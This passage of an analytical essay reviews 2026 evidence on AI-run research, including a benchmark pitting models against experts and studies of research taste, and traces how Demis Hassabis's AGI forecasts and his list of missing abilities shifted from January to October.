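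For comparison, 24 experts from companies and universities worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the researchers used the best result. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 17.4, the model was 2.3 times as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across the problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282 for Opus and $9,123 for an expert.

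The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, meaning they need less computation to reach an expert's result. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so they are pulling ahead of that result much more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions. It found many that combined or modified published techniques, but none with a component new to the literature. This fits Hassabis's doubts about originality, except that none of the experts' solutions contained such a component either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for a test of whether experts or models can invent one.

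In another experiment, the experimenters hid how they would score the results on four of the problems, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress, as real researchers usually must. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models tested, although with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. The experts did not try the harder version, so it is unclear how much worse they would have done.

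The researchers gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The accuracy of the best predictions was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the maximum that random variation allows. A model that predicts the results of experiments has a world model of AI research in the predictor sense, and better predictions would let it skip experiments not worth running.

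TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and other evidence suggests that this is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. But agreement with experts is an imperfect measure, since a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them.

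Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found the same pattern in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Which missing abilities AI might find

Continual learning looks like the best candidate on Hassabis's list for AI-run research, because experiments on it run on computers and many are easy to score. In the experiment with twenty invented facts, the best training method let a small model answer 46% of the questions, and an AI system could try thousands of variations to raise that number. It would take longer to check whether, after a year in a job, a system still remembers what it learned, though a simulated job could run faster than a real one.

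A model of the physical world is harder for AI-run research to supply. AI systems can design networks and write simulators, as Argon did when it taught a robot dog to use a pedal bin. But if nobody has recorded enough examples of robots handling wet towels, someone has to collect them, and Hassabis's point about hardware fully applies.

Original ideas may be the hardest thing to get from the loop, because no automatic test can distinguish deep questions from dull ones. If AI systems doing research need originality to find the missing parts, and originality is one of those parts, the loop can't supply it without help. Hassabis may have had something similar in mind when he said that closing the loop in messy fields might take AGI itself.

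That problem would disappear if the missing parts were new combinations of known techniques, which AI already produces. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a kind of search that Go programs had used for years, and few people would deny that it was a breakthrough.

The positions Hassabis and Amodei took in Davos are therefore compatible. Today's models may lack something important, and AI researchers built on LLMs may find it within a few years. Hassabis would then be right about the missing parts and Amodei about the speed. METR's estimate makes this more likely than it seemed in January, but none of these studies shows an AI system supplying any of the abilities on Hassabis's list. The evidence so far is that AI helps people improve models at things that are easy to measure.

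### Amodei's forecast for software engineers

In January, Amodei said that AI "might be" six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. Kahn reported that Amodei had said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, which omits both "might" and "most".

AI has become very good at programming. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks when it had up to twelve hours to improve a working program. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI translated Bun, a software tool with about 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in less than two weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI now does a large amount of the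 companies' research and development.

These tasks leave out part of an engineer's job. When AI translates a program, the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. An engineer responsible for a whole project also has to find out what users need, choose between designs and notice when the original request was a mistake. Anthropic's data suggest that people still lead its research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, in which Claude would not take the lead until mid-2027.

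Amodei's "most" is defensible if it refers to writing code at leading AI companies. "Maybe all" looks likely to miss its deadline, though probably by less than many sceptics expected in January.

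## How Hassabis's position changed from February to December 2026

At the start of 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and in October he said two to three. His list of what AI still lacked changed much less. It still included consistency and continual learning, and in June he repeated that AGI must understand the physical world. But he seems to have said less about needing a breakthrough.

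### Forecasts from February to October

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, Hassabis said of human-level intelligence, "I don't think we are there yet", according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets reported longer timelines from Hassabis at Davos and Delhi than the three to five years he gave later.

By April Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper. In January he had called talk of the singularity very premature, but in May he closed Google's I/O developer conference by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

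He explained the phrase a few days later to Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. By "singularity" Hassabis meant the new era that AGI would bring, and by "foothills" that a lot of work remained. This is much milder than Elon Musk's claim in January that humanity had already entered the singularity. Hassabis then put AGI at about 2030, plus or minus a year. (The Paper dates this conversation to June, when the school published it, but Levin mentions that the Google event was earlier the same week.)

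Hassabis's main reason was that AI agents had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year. He also said that several things he had expected later had already arrived, but he didn't name them. Useful agents are a good reason to expect fast progress, since companies will pay to improve them. They are weaker evidence that the gaps on his list are closing, because an agent that keeps good notes can be very useful without learning from experience the way he wants.

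Hassabis gave Axios a similar date. Michael Parekh's newsletter *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps up on AGI* (2026), which quotes the interview at length, reports that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. Axios attributed the change to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also admitted to using some terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing.

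In July, Hassabis wrote in an essay on X that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He gave his shortest forecast in October, in a Wall Street Journal interview with Ben Cohen. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." According to Kanchwala, Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years.

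| Date in 2026 | Where | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos | Five to ten years, but also a 50% chance by 2030 | 2031 to 2036, or an even chance by the end of 2030 |
| April | Interview reported by The Paper | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| May | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| May | Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
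| July | Essay on X | "A few short years away" | No year given |
| October | The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

It is unclear why the forecast moved again between May and October. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) credits progress in autonomous agents, but the remarks it cites are from May. The Paper says his judgement rests partly on Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, but doesn't quote him making that connection. In February, the company reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to other molecules. That result would be a poor reason to change the forecast, because a system can become much better at predicting how drugs bind without becoming any more general. At Stanford, Hassabis called AlphaFold "a specialized hybrid system".

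### How large the shift was

How much Hassabis's timeline shortened depends on which of his January forecasts is compared with his October one. In January he said AGI was "five to ten years" away, a range whose midpoint was the summer of 2033. In October he said "two to three years", which moved the midpoint to the spring of 2029, more than four years earlier. But in January he also gave an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If the midpoint of his October range was the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, that date became only about twenty months earlier.

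Some of the shorter wait is due to time passing. Even if he hadn't changed his mind, the wait until the end of 2030 would have fallen from almost five years in January to a little over four in October.

Hassabis's confidence may have shifted more than his dates did. He didn't attach probabilities to the October range, but if he saw a 25% chance of AGI before it began and a 25% chance after it ended, his chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be 75% or more, up from 50% in January. This is only one way to read the range.

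The change looks smaller when compared with his forecasts from before 2026. The Paper calls the October forecast his most urgent so far, and it did give the shortest wait in years. But in January 2025 he had said three to five years, which meant early 2028 to early 2030, and the October range falls entirely within that period. He moved to later dates in September 2025 before returning to the earlier ones.

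There is no clear sign that Hassabis also lowered his bar for AGI to reach an earlier date. In an April interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he said he had "always been very consistent" in defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His July essay used almost the same definition. He didn't mention the physical skill of elite athletes in either, though he had included it in Davos. Late 2028 is easier to defend if he now means only mental abilities. It is a very ambitious date if he still requires physical skill, since general models controlling a simulated robot in November couldn't get any laundry into a washing machine.

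### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in the first days of August. In his note to staff, which Google published with one from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, he wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and that "I feel it is close at hand". He wanted time to focus on the big picture and to influence what came next. Pichai wrote in his note that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on work outside the company.

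Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over after 13 years there. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app. Hassabis advises him, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the research needed to develop whatever Hassabis thinks is missing. On 29 November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google was back among the leaders in AI, as 이 (2026) reported in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*.

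The new role also changes how much weight Hassabis's forecasts deserve. He has less direct responsibility for selling Gemini, but his job now includes persuading governments to prepare for AGI, and people are more likely to prepare for something three years away than ten years away. He told Axios that this was part of why he used phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", but that doesn't show that he exaggerated the dates. The staff note is slight evidence that he believes the dates, although a leader also has reasons to tell employees that their goal is close.

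In September he became a director of the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays and research on AGI, alongside DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Google executive James Manyika. In their launch essay, the three directors acknowledge that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks but write, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute says its essays reflect their authors' ideas and aren't Google's official view. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

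One of the institute's first initiatives came from Hassabis, according to Internetua's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the Wall Street Journal interview. He had proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models for 30 days before release, and that passing could become a condition for entering the American market.

### What he still considered missing

In Delhi Hassabis named three gaps that he had already raised in Davos. NDTV lists them as continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. In April he gave the start-up investor Y Combinator a similar list, which 24matins summarises as continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. He may have included long-term planning under reasoning, since he had combined the two in Davos. In June he was still calling for continual learning.

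According to Internetua, Hassabis said in October that AGI, unlike today's models, would be able to think consistently and come up with original ideas. He stressed the word "general" because AGI must have a wide range of abilities rather than a few separate skills. He also described the Einstein test again, though reports disagree about which version he gave. In Internetua's account, a model trained on what people knew before 1901 tries to match Einstein's work of 1905, while Kanchwala reports the later version about general relativity.

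Hassabis raises consistency most regularly, from Delhi to the October interview, and the institute's essay contains much the same complaint. More training of the present kind is also most likely to fix this item. Continual learning doesn't appear in these accounts of the October interview, but they are short articles about a long profile, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about it.

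In April Hassabis also said that computing power was the biggest bottleneck at the time, according to The Paper. A shortage of computing power matters most to someone who thinks bigger models will be enough, but researchers also need computing power to test new ideas, so his remark is compatible with both views.

### Whether AGI still needs a world model

World models are not among the three gaps listed in NDTV's report from Delhi or in 24matins' summary of the April list. But long-term planning is one of the Delhi gaps, and Hassabis had said in Davos that planning requires a world model. He may have been naming the ability without explaining how he thought AI would get it.

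At Stanford, Hassabis told Levin that the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was probably how well transformers worked for language. He said a network could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation, which supports the other side of the argument. He suggested two explanations. One was that language contains more information about the world than linguists had thought, as he had already said in December 2025. The other was that human testers pass on some of their own experience when they judge a model's answers, though only "in a very low bandwidth way".

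For example, a tester who has seen glasses break will reject an answer in which one bounces off a stone floor. Choosing the better of two answers provides at most one bit of information. A million such choices provide at most 125 kilobytes, while a single uncompressed frame of 720p video is about 2.8 megabytes. However, most of that frame is unimportant background, while the tester's choice concerns something a person thought important. So human feedback could correct many of a model's worst mistakes about the physical world, but it is unlikely to teach a robot how hard to push a particular glass.

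Hassabis returned to the argument for world models in June, at an advertising festival in Cannes. Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked him whether AGI would come from text-based models that might soon improve themselves, such as Anthropic's Mythos, or would need a multimodal approach like Gemini's. Hassabis answered that Google was pursuing several approaches, including coding, and pushing each as far as it could. He said that a full AGI system must "be able to also understand the physical world around you", as quoted in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. He added that robots and assistants in smart glasses definitely need this ability.

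Albergotti said he would take that as a "no", according to the Chinese transcript in AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). The article's summary goes further and claims that self-improvement on code and text alone can't produce AGI. Hassabis's answer doesn't establish that, because he described what a finished AGI must be able to do, while Albergotti had asked how developers would reach it. A model that works only with text and code could still help to build one that understands the physical world.

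This fits his last answer on the Davos panel, where he treated world models as something researchers would need if self-improvement didn't deliver. In May he told Axios that he was so far seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. The headlines about the Cannes interview therefore exaggerated his view, much as the January headlines had.

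According to The AI Corner, he also said in Cannes that simulation matters to him because it lets a system "try out many things in theory and then select the best path", as AlphaGo did. This is a world model in the predictor sense, and he connected it to his early research on memory and imagination. But he gave no new evidence that LLMs can't learn to predict physical events well enough.

Hassabis had a commercial reason to favour a broad approach that week. Two of Google's best-known researchers, John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had just left for competitors. Google's share price had fallen almost 7% on the Monday. Hassabis told Albergotti that Google still had the broadest group of researchers in the industry. That breadth would be an advantage if AGI needs video, robots and language. This is a reason to be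 cautious about his emphasis, though he had been making the same argument long before those departures.

Hassabis kept the claim that AGI must understand the physical world, and he is not reported to have withdrawn it later in the year. His separate claim that this will take a new idea is harder to find after January. In Cannes he described Veo and Omni, Google's newer video model, as important for helping AI understand the world, and both were built with current training methods. At Stanford he said that researchers could "see what extra things are needed" and that all the leading laboratories were working on them, which sounds more like a list of engineering problems than a search for an unknown breakthrough.

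His shorter forecast leaves less time for a major breakthrough but doesn't rule one out. More than five years passed between the first transformer paper, in 2017, and ChatGPT. If developers need a year to train and test the final system, they would need every missing idea by the end of 2027 to have AGI at the end of 2028. Laboratories now adopt new methods much faster than they did in 2017, and AI agents can help with the experiments. Even so, someone who expects AGI within two to three years must think either that the missing ideas already exist in some early form or that researchers will find them very soon. Hassabis has not publicly said which he believes.
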